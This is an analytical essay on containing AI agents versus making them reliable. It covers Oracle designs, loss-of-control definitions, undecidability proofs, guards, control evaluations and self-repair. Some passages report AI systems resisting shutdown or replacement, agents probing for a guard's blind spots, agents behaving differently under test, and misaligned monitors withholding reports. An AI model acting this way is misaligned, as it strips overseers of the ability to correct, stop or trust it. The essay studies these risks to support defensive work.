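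In 2012, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, suggested allowing only yes-or-no answers as a precaution. With *n* such answers, there are $2^n$ possible messages, so one answer allows two and twenty allow about a million. A 500-character paragraph in an alphabet of 30 characters allows more than $10^{738}$. Before the company asks "Should we change our hosting provider?", its staff can check that they could live with either answer, which they can't do for a ten-page report. But they also learn much less from one word than from a report, and a wrong "yes" can still be expensive.

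Armstrong later worked on a design meant to remove any reason for an Oracle to influence its readers. A random device decides whether people will see a given answer, and a computer scores only the unseen answers, once the facts are known. Because the Oracle can gain only from answers that nobody reads, it should answer as if nobody will read them.

The design suits questions whose answers a machine can check later, such as what next month's hosting bill will be if nobody acts on the forecast, but not requests for a new business strategy. It also works only if the Oracle's only goal is a good score, so although the random device is part of the containment, the safety of the answers depends on motivation selection.

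Containing an Oracle doesn't stop a competitor from giving a similar model a bank account and getting more work out of it, so even a perfectly contained system may not stay in use for long.

### Loss of control

The 2026 Singapore Consensus uses the term "loss of control" only where people have no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) instead defines the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its provisions on loss of control apply to the most capable models.

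The Code does not require the loss of control to be lasting, and it distinguishes three abilities that can fail independently. If a developer can still switch a model off but can no longer change its goals by retraining it, the Code's description seems to apply. The Singapore definition probably doesn't, because switching the model off is a clear path back to control. An agent that nobody can reach for two minutes because of a network fault would be "out of control" under the ISO/IEC definition, but neither the Code nor the Singapore definition is about such faults.

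The Singapore definition includes both systems that actively undermine control measures and cases where people passively give control away. Containment mainly helps against the first. The abilities that would let a system undermine control include planning on its own, evading oversight, persuading people, obtaining money and computing power, and carrying out cyberattacks. A company can restrict whom an agent may email even if it can't easily remove the agent's skill at persuasion.

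Containment does much less against passive loss of control. If the agent does well, the company may double the agent's budget every year and let it sign contracts. The agent never exceeds its limits because the company keeps loosening them. The Singapore Consensus also considers people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems and AI systems gradually accumulating economic, cultural and governmental influence, neither of which involves a system escaping containment.

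### Why no program can check every program for harm

Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it is harmful. This is a problem for a company that hopes to avoid tight limits on an agent by checking each of its plans and blocking only the harmful ones.

They write *R* for a program and *D* for its input. *Harm(R, D)* is a procedure that always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people. A second procedure, *Control(R, D)*, disables the program if the answer is yes and allows it to run if the answer is no. The proof assumes that *Harm* exists and derives a contradiction:

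1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* only computes and has no connection to the outside world, so running it can't hurt anyone.
2. Build a new program, *HaltHarm*, that runs *T* on *I* and then carries out an action that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. If *T* finishes, *HaltHarm* goes on to the harmful action. If *T* runs for ever, *HaltHarm* never reaches it.
4. Ask *Harm* about this new program. The answer is yes exactly when *T* finishes:

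$$\mathit{Harm}(\mathit{HaltHarm},(T,I))=\text{true}\iff T(I)\text{ halts}$$

5. Because *T* and *I* could be anything, *Harm* would solve the halting problem.

Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem. A common version of his argument starts by assuming that a procedure *Halt(P, I)* can always determine whether program *P* finishes on input *I*. We could then write a program *Q* that takes the code of any program *P* and uses *Halt* to check whether *P* finishes when given its own code. *Q* loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When *Q* is given its own code, it stops exactly when *Halt*'s answer is that it doesn't, so *Halt* is wrong about *Q*.

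To extend the argument from programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program, and that the state of the world can supply it with any input. They also assume that the machine's language contains at least one operation that harms people. A perfect check on such a machine would then be a perfect check on all programs.

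### What the proof leaves open

The proof depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A box that never lets the machine act would prevent every harmful action, but it fails this definition because it also blocks harmless actions. Lampson used a weaker requirement, since he accepted that confinement might stop honest programs from working.

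The proof therefore doesn't rule out a checker that rejects some safe programs. The company could refuse to run any code that contains a payment command, even if the code would never reach that command. Such a checker always gives an answer and never passes a program that pays anyone, provided programs can't make payments any other way. But the proof does imply that any checker that always gives an answer and never passes a harmful program must reject infinitely many harmless ones. If it rejected only finitely many, someone could list them as exceptions and make the checker perfect, which the proof rules out.

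Alfonseca and colleagues accept a small error rate in approximate checks, but those errors need not include any missed harm, because a checker can be made cautious enough that all its errors are false alarms.

The proof also does not apply when running time is limited. If the computer cuts off *T* after a million steps, a checker can run *T* in isolation for that many steps and see whether it finishes. Real computers also have finite memory. A machine with *b* bits of memory and no further input has only $2^b$ possible states, so if it runs for longer than $2^b$ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop for ever. Someone could therefore decide the halting problem for any real computer in principle, but this is hopeless in practice because the number of possible states for a single kilobyte has 2,467 digits.

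Time limits are more useful for restricting an agent's access than for predicting its behavior. If the agent's login expires after an hour, the company knows that the agent can do at most an hour's worth of damage through it. Predicting what the agent would do in that hour would require simulating the suppliers' replies as well as the agent.

The third way around the proof is to examine one program at a time. CSER traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who showed in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property. CSER replies that engineers care about particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers have also proved much larger programs correct, including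 an operating system. *On Controllability of AI*, which is otherwise pessimistic about containment, also says that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues' busy beaver example illustrates this distinction. A busy beaver is a simple machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops, leaving as many symbols on the tape as any halting machine with the same number of states can. No general procedure can decide which machines are busy beavers. When the paper appeared in 2021, the best five-state machine known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians had not settled whether about 40 others ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and confirmed that no five-state machine could beat the best one known. The six-state case is far harder, which fits the paper's point that the difficulty grows without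 limit.

CSER also suggests that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people want it to solve, such as epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that those problems aren't arbitrary, so solving them doesn't require running arbitrary programs. It may be right about what is possible, but many current agents routinely write and run code, and removing that ability would sacrifice a lot of usefulness for a proof.

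The company can often prove something about a smaller program instead. If a short piece of code decides which of the agent's commands reach the server, and no rule in that code lets a deletion through, the company doesn't need to determine whether the agent would ever try to delete anything. This kind of containment removes the harmful operation that Alfonseca and colleagues assume is available.

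Harmful emails, unlike deletions, are hard to recognise, because whether an email does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. Nobody can write a *Harm* procedure that checks for this, even for one agent on one afternoon. CSER concedes that its argument doesn't make AI systems predictable in practice, and that complex programs can have unintended consequences. This practical difficulty is probably a bigger obstacle to containing agents than the halting problem.

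Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* combines the undecidability proof with four other arguments. Her definition of complete control requires fully predicting an AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. She is probably right that nobody can achieve this for a superintelligence. But a spending cap enforced by the bank doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's actions, so arguments against full prediction don't count against it.

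An order to stop doesn't contradict itself, so Haider's argument about orders that do, such as "Disobey this order", doesn't apply to it. She gives more useful evidence about shutdown, describing a simulation by Ryan Carey in which an AI ignored shutdown commands when its reward function gave it too little incentive to obey. The result supports putting the off switch where it can work without the AI's cooperation. Haider recommends managing risk and accepting imperfect containment rather than pursuing complete control.

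### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI can't be both safe and fully under human control. By "control" he means having the final say over what happens, which is broader than ISO/IEC's ability to intervene. He distinguishes four kinds, using a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger still decides |
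|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | Whether, when and where to stop |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder | Whether to stop |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop | The purpose of the stop, if the car has guessed correctly |
| Delegated | Drives to a gym without being asked, because it thinks a workout would do the passenger good | Nothing |

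Explicit control is unsafe because people give foolish, contradictory and sometimes malicious orders. Under delegated control, the car may look after the passenger well, but the passenger is no longer in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that people can either hand control to an AI or keep it themselves, and that neither option gives them both safety and control. He also considers merging humans with machines, but expects the human brain to become a bottleneck and eventually be removed from the combined system.

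The argument works at the two ends of the table, but in the middle it works only if safety and control are all or nothing. Under implicit control, the passenger avoids most of the danger by giving up the choice of exactly where to stop, and most passengers would gladly accept that. Yampolskiy replies that partial safety doesn't exist when humanity's survival is at stake. But a 1% chance of extinction is much better than a 10% chance, and he also writes that the best people can hope for is safer AI.

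Yampolskiy's four kinds of control also differ only in how the car treats the passenger's wishes, and none limits what the car can do. A motor that can't exceed 20 miles an hour would make a sudden stop less dangerous, and a fenced track would restrict a car under delegated control to the gyms inside the fence. Yampolskiy thinks such limits are at best temporary against a superintelligence. He chose to study the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. The company's agent is somewhere between the two, so his conclusion doesn't settle whether the company can contain it.

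In his article, Yampolskiy quotes several researchers who had already published objections to this kind of pessimism. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it, though he is far from optimistic about finding one in time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, observes that researchers usually either solve clean algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible, so early failures to solve one are weak evidence that it can't be done. Another writer, Baumann, gives about an 80% chance that developers will align advanced AI with its operators' goals, at least in a narrow sense. He argues that designers are free to choose an AI's structure and goals, and need only one approach to work.

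Yampolskiy answers that these are opinions, and that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. This is a fair criticism, but his argument from the four kinds of control doesn't prove it unsolvable either. The argument shows that some ways of sharing decisions between people and machines have drawbacks, but not that every way has unacceptable ones.

### Evidence on loss of control in 2026

The 2026 Singapore Consensus judged that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control, though evidence was growing for each of the abilities they would need. In some experiments, AI systems have already used these abilities in limited ways, for example to avoid being replaced. Other researchers have studied whether agents can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software around them. The Consensus treats the results as early evidence about separate abilities, which depend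 on the model, task, budget and surrounding software.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites a report by the AI developer Anthropic that people misused its model in 2025 to carry out a largely automated set of cyberattacks. It also cites projects such as Conway and Moltbook, in which agents pursue goals largely on their own and have earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. People chose to give those agents their freedom, so the projects aren't evidence of whether a limit would have held.

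## Whether containment is a reliability problem

A payment cap limits the agent only if the bank's software enforces it correctly, so containment always depends on something being reliable. Some engineers treat containment itself as another reliability problem, which can be defined, tested and recorded in the same way as a missed hand or a double payment. If they are right, Arm's distinction is mostly a matter of convenience. Others argue that a general agent breaks the assumptions behind reliability methods.

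### The case for one problem

A system fails when it departs from its specified or expected behaviour, whatever the cause. If the company's agent empties the account, it has failed, whether it misread an invoice or was pursuing a goal of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this reasoning to future systems that can set their own goals. They class the pursuit of goals contrary to human interests as a failure of dependability, their umbrella term for safety, security, reliability and similar properties. On this view, engineers should treat contrary goals like any other hazard, by writing requirements that reduce the danger and showing that the system meets them.

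Pan and colleagues make room for containment breaches in a scheme with four levels of failure. The examples here use the company's agent:

| Level | Where the failure arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or its software | The agent reads £1,200 as £12,000 |
| 2. Operational loop | The cycle of planning, acting and checking | It keeps retrying a payment that has already gone through |
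| 3. Agentic conduct | Actions outside what the agent may do | It pays from an account it has no permission to use |
| 4. Network and governance | Links between agents, and the people overseeing them | Two agents each rely on the other to check a new supplier |

One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity tests in which agents acted on real systems outside the test. They count these breaches as reliability failures because the agents operated outside the envelope specified for the test.

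This is useful in practice because, when the backups disappear overnight, the company often can't tell whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or had some other aim. It needs a log, a recycle bin and a narrower login in either case, and a count of unauthorised deletions covers both causes. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account, advice that doesn't depend on a theory of what the agent wants.

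Still, a shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee that the same methods work. Bloomfield and Rushby note that, strictly, security concerns the effect of the surroundings on a system, while dependability concerns the system's effect on its surroundings, though they treat the two together for their purposes. A safe can fail because its hinge rusts through or because a burglar opens it, but opening and closing the door 3,000 times wouldn't measure the risk of burglary.

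### Trusting the AI or trusting its guards

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to justify confidence in a system that contains AI. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Under the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and rely on guards, which are simpler components that check or block what it does. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain origin in a similar way. Many designs fall between the two perspectives, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the AI behaving well.

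The dependability perspective is close to containment, because a guard that doesn't rely on the AI can work equally well whether the AI is confused or hostile. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the AI if the aircraft leaves that airspace. Neither system uses AI, so engineers can assure both by established methods. Designers can sometimes change the job to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track.

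On an ordinary road, the guard has to recognise cyclists and pedestrians, which usually requires machine learning. The guard may then make the same kinds of error as the system it guards. The bank's spending cap doesn't need AI, but a filter for harmful emails probably would.

Bloomfield and Rushby are most doubtful about guards for general-purpose AI, because the people who build the guard don't know what the AI will be used for. If someone asks a language model to rewrite an essay, the guard may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker improving their English from a student hiding plagiarism. Restrictions built into the model also share its understanding of the situation, and therefore its mistakes. They accept that such restrictions can help, but they don't accept that anyone can assure the benefit. They want developers to let customers attach external checks once the application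 is known.

They conclude that guarding is infeasible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of tasks, and turn to aligning its goals instead. That seems too sweeping, since the bank's cap doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. Guarding against every kind of harm looks infeasible, but a company can still enforce a particular limit.

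### Three premises for a separate problem

The argument that containment is a different problem has three premises:

1. A reliability claim needs an operating envelope, and a general agent has none.
2. A capable agent selects the cases that its guards face, so those cases are not a random sample.
3. Some harms cannot be undone, so nobody can learn from the failures and fix their causes.

### Giving a general agent an envelope

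Engineers can anticipate the hazards of a specific system from its function and surroundings. For a general-purpose system, they would have to consider every function and setting. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a general-purpose model supports many applications and so faces more demands than any one of them. Such a model should perhaps meet a higher standard, even though it is harder to assure.

The best objection is that nobody has to use a general agent for everything. If the company uses its agent only to pay invoices in pounds from forty existing suppliers, it can specify the agent's operating envelope and count failures. A narrow role can also remove hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a medical advice system need not query its language model about chemical weapons, and that its designers should prevent it from doing so.

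This objection is sound, but it relies on containment. Writing "invoices in pounds only" in a document doesn't stop the agent from doing anything else. Designers of self-driving cars face the same problem when they approve a car only for motorways. The car has to detect when it is leaving the permitted conditions and hand over or stop, and engineers have to show that the detector is reliable too. The company needs a guard that rejects payments in other currencies or to new suppliers. With that guard in place, the agent is much more like a specific system, and the company can start measuring how often it gets an invoice wrong. A general agent therefore usually needs to be contained before anyone can make a claim about its reliability.

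Even if the agent has a narrow role, the company cannot choose who emails the agent. The company would have to state which kinds of fraud its reliability claim covers, and fraudsters will presumably try the other kinds.

### When the attempts are not random

Suppose testers find that a guard misses one forbidden payment in 1,000. If the agent makes *n* forbidden attempts, each with the same independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

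$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

If a guard fails to stop 1 in 1,000 forbidden attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 100 attempts, 63% over 1,000 and 95% over 3,000. This guard may be good enough for an agent that makes one forbidden attempt a year, but it will probably fail within two weeks if the agent makes 100 a day.

Even this calculation may be too kind to the guard. A guard with fixed rules gives the same answer every time it sees the same payment, so its miss rate depends on which payments people try. Let $q_k$ be the share of attempts that are of kind *k*, and let $m_k$ be the guard's miss rate for that kind. The overall miss rate is

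$$\sum_k q_k m_k$$

Suppose the testers try 1,000 kinds of forbidden payment equally often, and the guard always stops 999 of them and never stops the other. Its measured miss rate is 0.001. An agent that uses only the missed kind will get past the same guard every time, because it has replaced the testers' values of $q_k$ with its own.

Containment has to hold in the worst case the agent can find, but a failure rate is an average over the cases that arise. Running more random tests of the same kind therefore cannot establish that containment will hold in the worst case.

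The objection to this premise is that it applies only if the agent works against the guard. An agent that misreads invoices makes the same errors whatever the guard can catch, so a random sample of those errors is a fair test of the guard. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to drastically reduce the risk from mistakes. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider.

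Their distinction doesn't quite suit this argument. They define "knowingly" so broadly that misalignment includes a loan system biased against minority applicants, although such a system does nothing to get past a guard. An agent can also find a guard's weak spots without any ill will. An agent told to reduce the company's hosting bill may try one way of freeing storage after another until something works. This process selects for an attempt that the guard didn't stop. The risk to the guard depends on whether the agent keeps searching after a refusal, whatever its motive.

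A simple improvement would be for the guard to suspend the agent after three refusals and call a member of staff. The chance of a miss before the suspension would then be only 0.3%, compared with 63% over 1,000 attempts. These figures assume that the agent has no information about what the guard misses, since an agent with that information would need only one attempt to get past it.

The other part of the objection is that security engineers have always dealt with opponents who choose how to attack. They hire a red team, a group that plays the attacker, rather than relying on random samples. Shah and colleagues describe a version for AI called a control evaluation, in which the red team trains or prompts the model itself to attempt a harmless stand-in for the harmful act and measures how often it succeeds.

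A control evaluation gives much better evidence about the worst case than random testing, but it can't easily support an estimate of how often the system will fail in real use. If a red team tries for three weeks to beat a company's safeguards and fails, the company has learned that they are hard for that team to beat in that time. A more capable agent may still beat them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider red teaming far too weak for the catastrophic risks that some developers use it to assess.

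So selection is an obstacle to treating containment as ordinary reliability, at least for agents that search. Engineers can still try to remove the weak cases altogether, as the bank does when it applies one total to every payment, instead of trying to make those cases rare.

### What a second guard adds

Adding a second guard with the same miss rate would cut misses from one attempt in 1,000 to one in a million if the two guards failed independently. But some situations are hard for every system to interpret, so different systems can fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example, in which two systems with failure probabilities of $10^{-4}$ reach $10^{-8}$ together, and call the reasoning simplistic.

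Let *p* be each guard's miss rate and β the share of its misses that come from causes common to both. If the rest are independent, the chance that both miss an attempt is roughly

$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With $p=10^{-3}$ and a tenth of the misses shared, the first term is $10^{-4}$ and the second is less than $10^{-6}$. The shared failures account for nearly all of the total:

| Guards | Chance of missing one attempt | Chance of at least one miss in 1,000 attempts |
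|---|---|---|
| One | $10^{-3}$ | 63% |
| Two, 10% of misses shared | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | 10% |
| Two, 1% of misses shared | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | 1.1% |
| Two, independent | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1% |

If the two guards share a tenth of their misses, the second is still worth having, but it makes the company ten times safer rather than the thousand times it would if their misses were independent. Even if they share only one miss in 1,000, the combined miss rate is about double the rate for independent guards.

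The company can't easily find out how many misses the two guards share. One way is to show the second guard attempts that the first one missed. If the second guard stops 29 out of 29, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the second guard shares fewer than a tenth of the first guard's misses. Finding those 29 takes about 29,000 forbidden attempts, roughly as many as testing the pair directly for a rate of $10^{-4}$. Testing a claim of one in a million would take about 3 million. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody can feasibly validate full independence, though modest confidence is possible.

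Relying on two guards is especially risky when both are built on the same AI model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents using the same model often failed together, and they advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. Shah and colleagues add that an AI monitor might itself be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees, in which case the guards' failures would be coordinated.

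Nuclear power stations use several layers without claiming that the layers are independent. The ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if the plant nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if it goes too far. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the safety claim depends on the shutdown system alone. The other layers mostly reduce how often the station needs an expensive emergency stop. The company could similarly use an AI monitor to query odd payments but base its claim about the largest possible loss on the bank's cap.

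If the agent searches for gaps, how often two guards miss the same bad payment matters less than whether they ever do. Two mediocre guards will stop every bad payment if they never miss the same one, but an agent that finds a blind spot shared by two excellent guards will get past both.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Reliability engineers improve a system partly by studying its failures. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for causes, and the US regulator can order repairs or ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the planes keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

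Shah and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which they call "observe and mitigate", for many risks of new technology. A developer releases the technology in stages, watches for harm, and tightens the safeguards where it appears. They reject this approach for severe harms, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity, because waiting for the first one would be unacceptable. They cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent, where scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and used theoretical analysis to rule it out.

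A failure can be irreversible for its victims but not for society. A plane crash is irreversible for the people on board, but the industry can learn from it because other planes are still flying. If an agent deletes a company's only backups, that company can't recover them, but other companies can change their settings the same week. Shah and colleagues likewise don't count a self-driving car crash as severe. Learning from failure stops working when the first failure damages the society that would have to learn from it. Most of what the company's agent could do would be far less damaging.

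The best objection is that engineers can also learn from near misses. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that recovering after a failure isn't workable when the failure would be irreversible, but they suggest using the same techniques for early warning. For example, engineers might require a self-driving car to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. A car that passes at 80 centimetres reveals a problem with its sensors or design without hurting anybody. Aviation gets many such warnings because regulators require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so a fault often appears first as a lesser failure.

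The company can treat every payment that the bank refuses as a near miss. Forty refusals in a month would be a warning without a loss. But if the number then falls to two, the agent may have become better at its job or only better at avoiding refusals. Refusals also provide no evidence about routes that no guard monitors. If failures have the heavy tail that Koopman suspects, the next disaster may have a cause that never produced a near miss.

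Near misses are useful evidence, but they aren't enough for the worst harms. Bloomfield and Rushby speculate that existential risks might require a failure rate of about $10^{-12}$. As in aviation, confidence in such a rate would have to come mostly from understanding the system, not from testing. This rules out trial and error as the main method for severe harms, but not the rest of dependability engineering.

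Shah and colleagues also plan to use a tool from that field, the safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. They describe four kinds of safety case for misalignment. Developers might argue that the AI couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried, that supervisors would notice and stop it, that its training gave it the intended goals, or that they understand its workings well enough to know its outputs are safe. The first two fit Bloomfield and Rushby's dependability perspective fairly well because they don't require the AI to have good goals, while the other two fit the trustworthiness perspective. Shah and colleagues warn that developers may soon be unable to argue that an AI couldn't cause severe harm, and that they are still far from being able to make the argument based on understanding its workings.

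### Doing without the general agent

Some of these difficulties would disappear if nobody needed a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a wide range of AI services, each with a bounded task, could provide general capabilities without one agent that pursues open-ended goals. Such a service could have broad knowledge without broad powers to act. Drexler's main example is translation. A translator might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its task ends when it has turned one text into another.

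Drexler also separates developing a service from using it. Developers build a stable product for a stated purpose, so they can test it extensively before release. That would answer the objection about envelopes, since every service would have its own. He thinks people have little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, because speed matters less in such decisions and people can judge the AI's advice themselves. He expects more pressure to hand over control in markets and on battlefields, where reaction time matters.

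Drexler concedes that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world. The company bought its agent for that reason. It could instead buy an invoice reader, a payment scheduler and a program that suggests hosting savings, and have an employee connect them. That would be safer but would probably take more staff time. If the company later buys a fourth program to decide when to call the other three, the combination could have much the same scope as the agent it replaced. Drexler's list of open problems includes how to keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

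Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the study of agent reliability, expect people to keep using general AI but to control it by familiar means. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without fully solving alignment, through methods such as auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and least privilege. They also expect businesses to demand reliable performance on minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones, because poorly controlled AI would make too many costly errors.

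This is good advice for the company, which should certainly let the agent pay a few small bills before large ones. As a prediction, it depends on buyers being patient, but some people have already given agents a great deal of freedom. It also assumes that good conduct on minor tasks is evidence of good conduct on important ones. An agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test would undermine that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an important engineering problem that developers should deal with before and after release.

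Shah and colleagues share much of this outlook for ordinary risks, but differ about how much time there will be. They find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030 and could speed up AI research so much that developers have very little time to notice and respond to a problem. They therefore want protections in place before there is clear evidence of the danger, though they admit that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. Even so, they assume that abilities won't jump suddenly when developers add a little more computing power or research effort, which lets them test their methods on weaker systems first.

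The disagreement is therefore mostly about the future of AI, and only partly about how to engineer it. A company that pays hosting bills doesn't have to settle the disagreement, since a spending cap is worth having on either view. The developer of a very capable model has more at stake. If it prepares for misaligned AI and none appears, it has wasted money and perhaps delayed useful products. But if it treats a hostile agent as merely error-prone, it will draw wrong conclusions from its tests.

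### Four combinations

Suppose the factory fits its press with a light curtain that meets the integrity level its risk assessment requires. The press is then reliable and contained, even though its vision model still sometimes misses a hand. As Leveson's argument implies, the press could still be unsafe, because a worker might reach in from a side the curtain doesn't cover.

Without the curtain, the press is contained but not reliable, and it will miss about one hand a year. For the agent, being contained but not reliable can be acceptable. Suppose it is allowed to pay only existing suppliers, up to £5,000 a month in total, and it gets one invoice in ten wrong. The staff will be annoyed and spend some afternoons recovering money, but the company knows roughly how bad a month can get, so it can decide whether to put up with that.

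The risk from an agent that is reliable but not contained is easier to overlook. Suppose an agent pays 12,000 invoices in a year with one error, and the company responds by removing its payment cap and its list of approved suppliers. The record is good evidence of how the agent will handle similar invoices, but poor evidence of how it will handle a new type of bill or a skilled fraudster. Because the record is good, nobody is checking the payments, and the only limit left on a loss is the account balance.

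The agent in its original form is close to being neither contained nor reliable, since only its payments have a limit and nobody has defined failure for its work on the hosting bill. The company should probably start with containment, because removing the agent's permission to delete would take an afternoon, while supporting a claim of fewer than one wrong invoice in 1,000 requires about 3,000 invoices without an error. A low payment cap would also limit the cost of any errors in those 3,000 invoices, though the results will be weaker evidence of reliability once the company raises the cap.

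## Self-repair: when a system restores its own function

Three thousand correct invoice payments in a row are good evidence about an agent only if the same agent made all of them. Suppose an update corrupts the agent's invoice reader on day 40. The agent detects that the totals no longer add up and reinstalls last week's version, so it is working again before anyone arrives at the office. Arm lists this ability, self-repair, as one of three that increase the risk, although a system that can repair itself sounds safer than one that can't.

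### What counts as a repair

A system repairs itself when it restores its own specified function after a fault. Redundancy alone doesn't do this. A press with two cameras can keep working after one fails, but the failed camera stays broken until someone replaces it. An agent that resends a payment request after the bank's server times out hasn't repaired itself either, because nothing in the agent was broken. University of Edinburgh slides on the safety standard IEC 61508 list fault correction by AI separately from retrying and from returning to an earlier saved state. They also list dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system moves its work to the parts that still function.

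If the agent replaces its corrupted reader with a faster one, that is an improvement. Repair and improvement are harder to tell apart when the fault was there from the start. Suppose the reader has always misread invoices with two totals, and the agent rewrites the faulty code. This is a repair because the agent now meets its specification for the first time, but the company also has code that nobody has run before.

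A system can restore its function only if that function is specified. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that fault tolerance depends on well-defined requirements, because nothing can recognise an error without them. The agent can check that an invoice adds up, but the instruction "bring down the hosting bill" doesn't describe a state it could return to.

### IBM's self-healing software

The idea of self-healing software owes a lot to IBM, which warned in 2001 that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to run. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), described systems that would manage themselves once administrators had set the goals. The word "autonomic" refers to the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort. IBM listed self-healing separately from self-optimisation, though Kephart and Chess expected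 the distinction to blur.

In their main example, an accounting system installs an upgrade with five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then studies the logs and the links between modules, identifies which of the three is faulty, and sends a report to a software developer, who fixes the code. In a more ambitious version, the system looks for a known patch that matches its diagnosis, installs it and retests, and alerts a programmer only if there is no such patch.

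Each component in this design has a manager, a program that monitors the component, analyses its condition, and plans and carries out a response. Engineers can test the manager on its own, as with ISO/IEC's separate controlling part. Kephart and Chess thought this separation might eventually disappear. It has largely disappeared in many agents built on a language model, because the same model does the work, detects problems and chooses a response. A fault in the model can therefore also make its diagnosis wrong.

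Most of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well with broken tools, but the test measured only whether an agent still completed its tasks. An agent scored the same whether it retried the tool, repaired it or worked around it. Kephart and Chess also accepted workarounds, suggesting that a component might replace a failing supplier without diagnosing the problem. If the company's agent loses access to the payment system, the company will care whether the agent waited or found another way to pay.

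### What faster repair buys

Availability is the share of time for which a system is working:

$$A=\frac{\text{MTBF}}{\text{MTBF}+\text{MTTR}}$$

MTBF is the mean time between failures, counted here as running time, and MTTR is the mean time to repair. With 1,000 hours between failures and 10 hours for each repair, availability is 99.0%, or about 87 hours of downtime a year. If the system can repair itself in 0.1 hours, availability rises to 99.99% and downtime falls to about 53 minutes a year. With 10-hour repairs, the system would need to run for roughly 100,000 hours between failures to reach the same availability.

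Faster repair does not change reliability. If failures arrive at a constant rate of one per 1,000 hours, the chance of a full day without one is $e^{-24/1000}$, or 97.6%, however quick the repairs are. Quick repair suits a website, which loses a few visitors while it is down, but it does little for a worker if the vision model fails to detect a hand and repairs itself six minutes later.

Repair time also includes the time it takes to notice the fault. If a corrupted reader goes unnoticed for 40 hours, six-minute repairs give an availability of 96.1%, and ten-hour repairs give 95.2%. Availability depends too on the faults the system can't repair. If it repairs 95% of faults in 0.1 hours and people repair the rest in 10 hours, the average repair takes about 0.6 hours and availability is 99.94%. The faults that people repair cause 84% of the downtime.

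### What the safety standard advises

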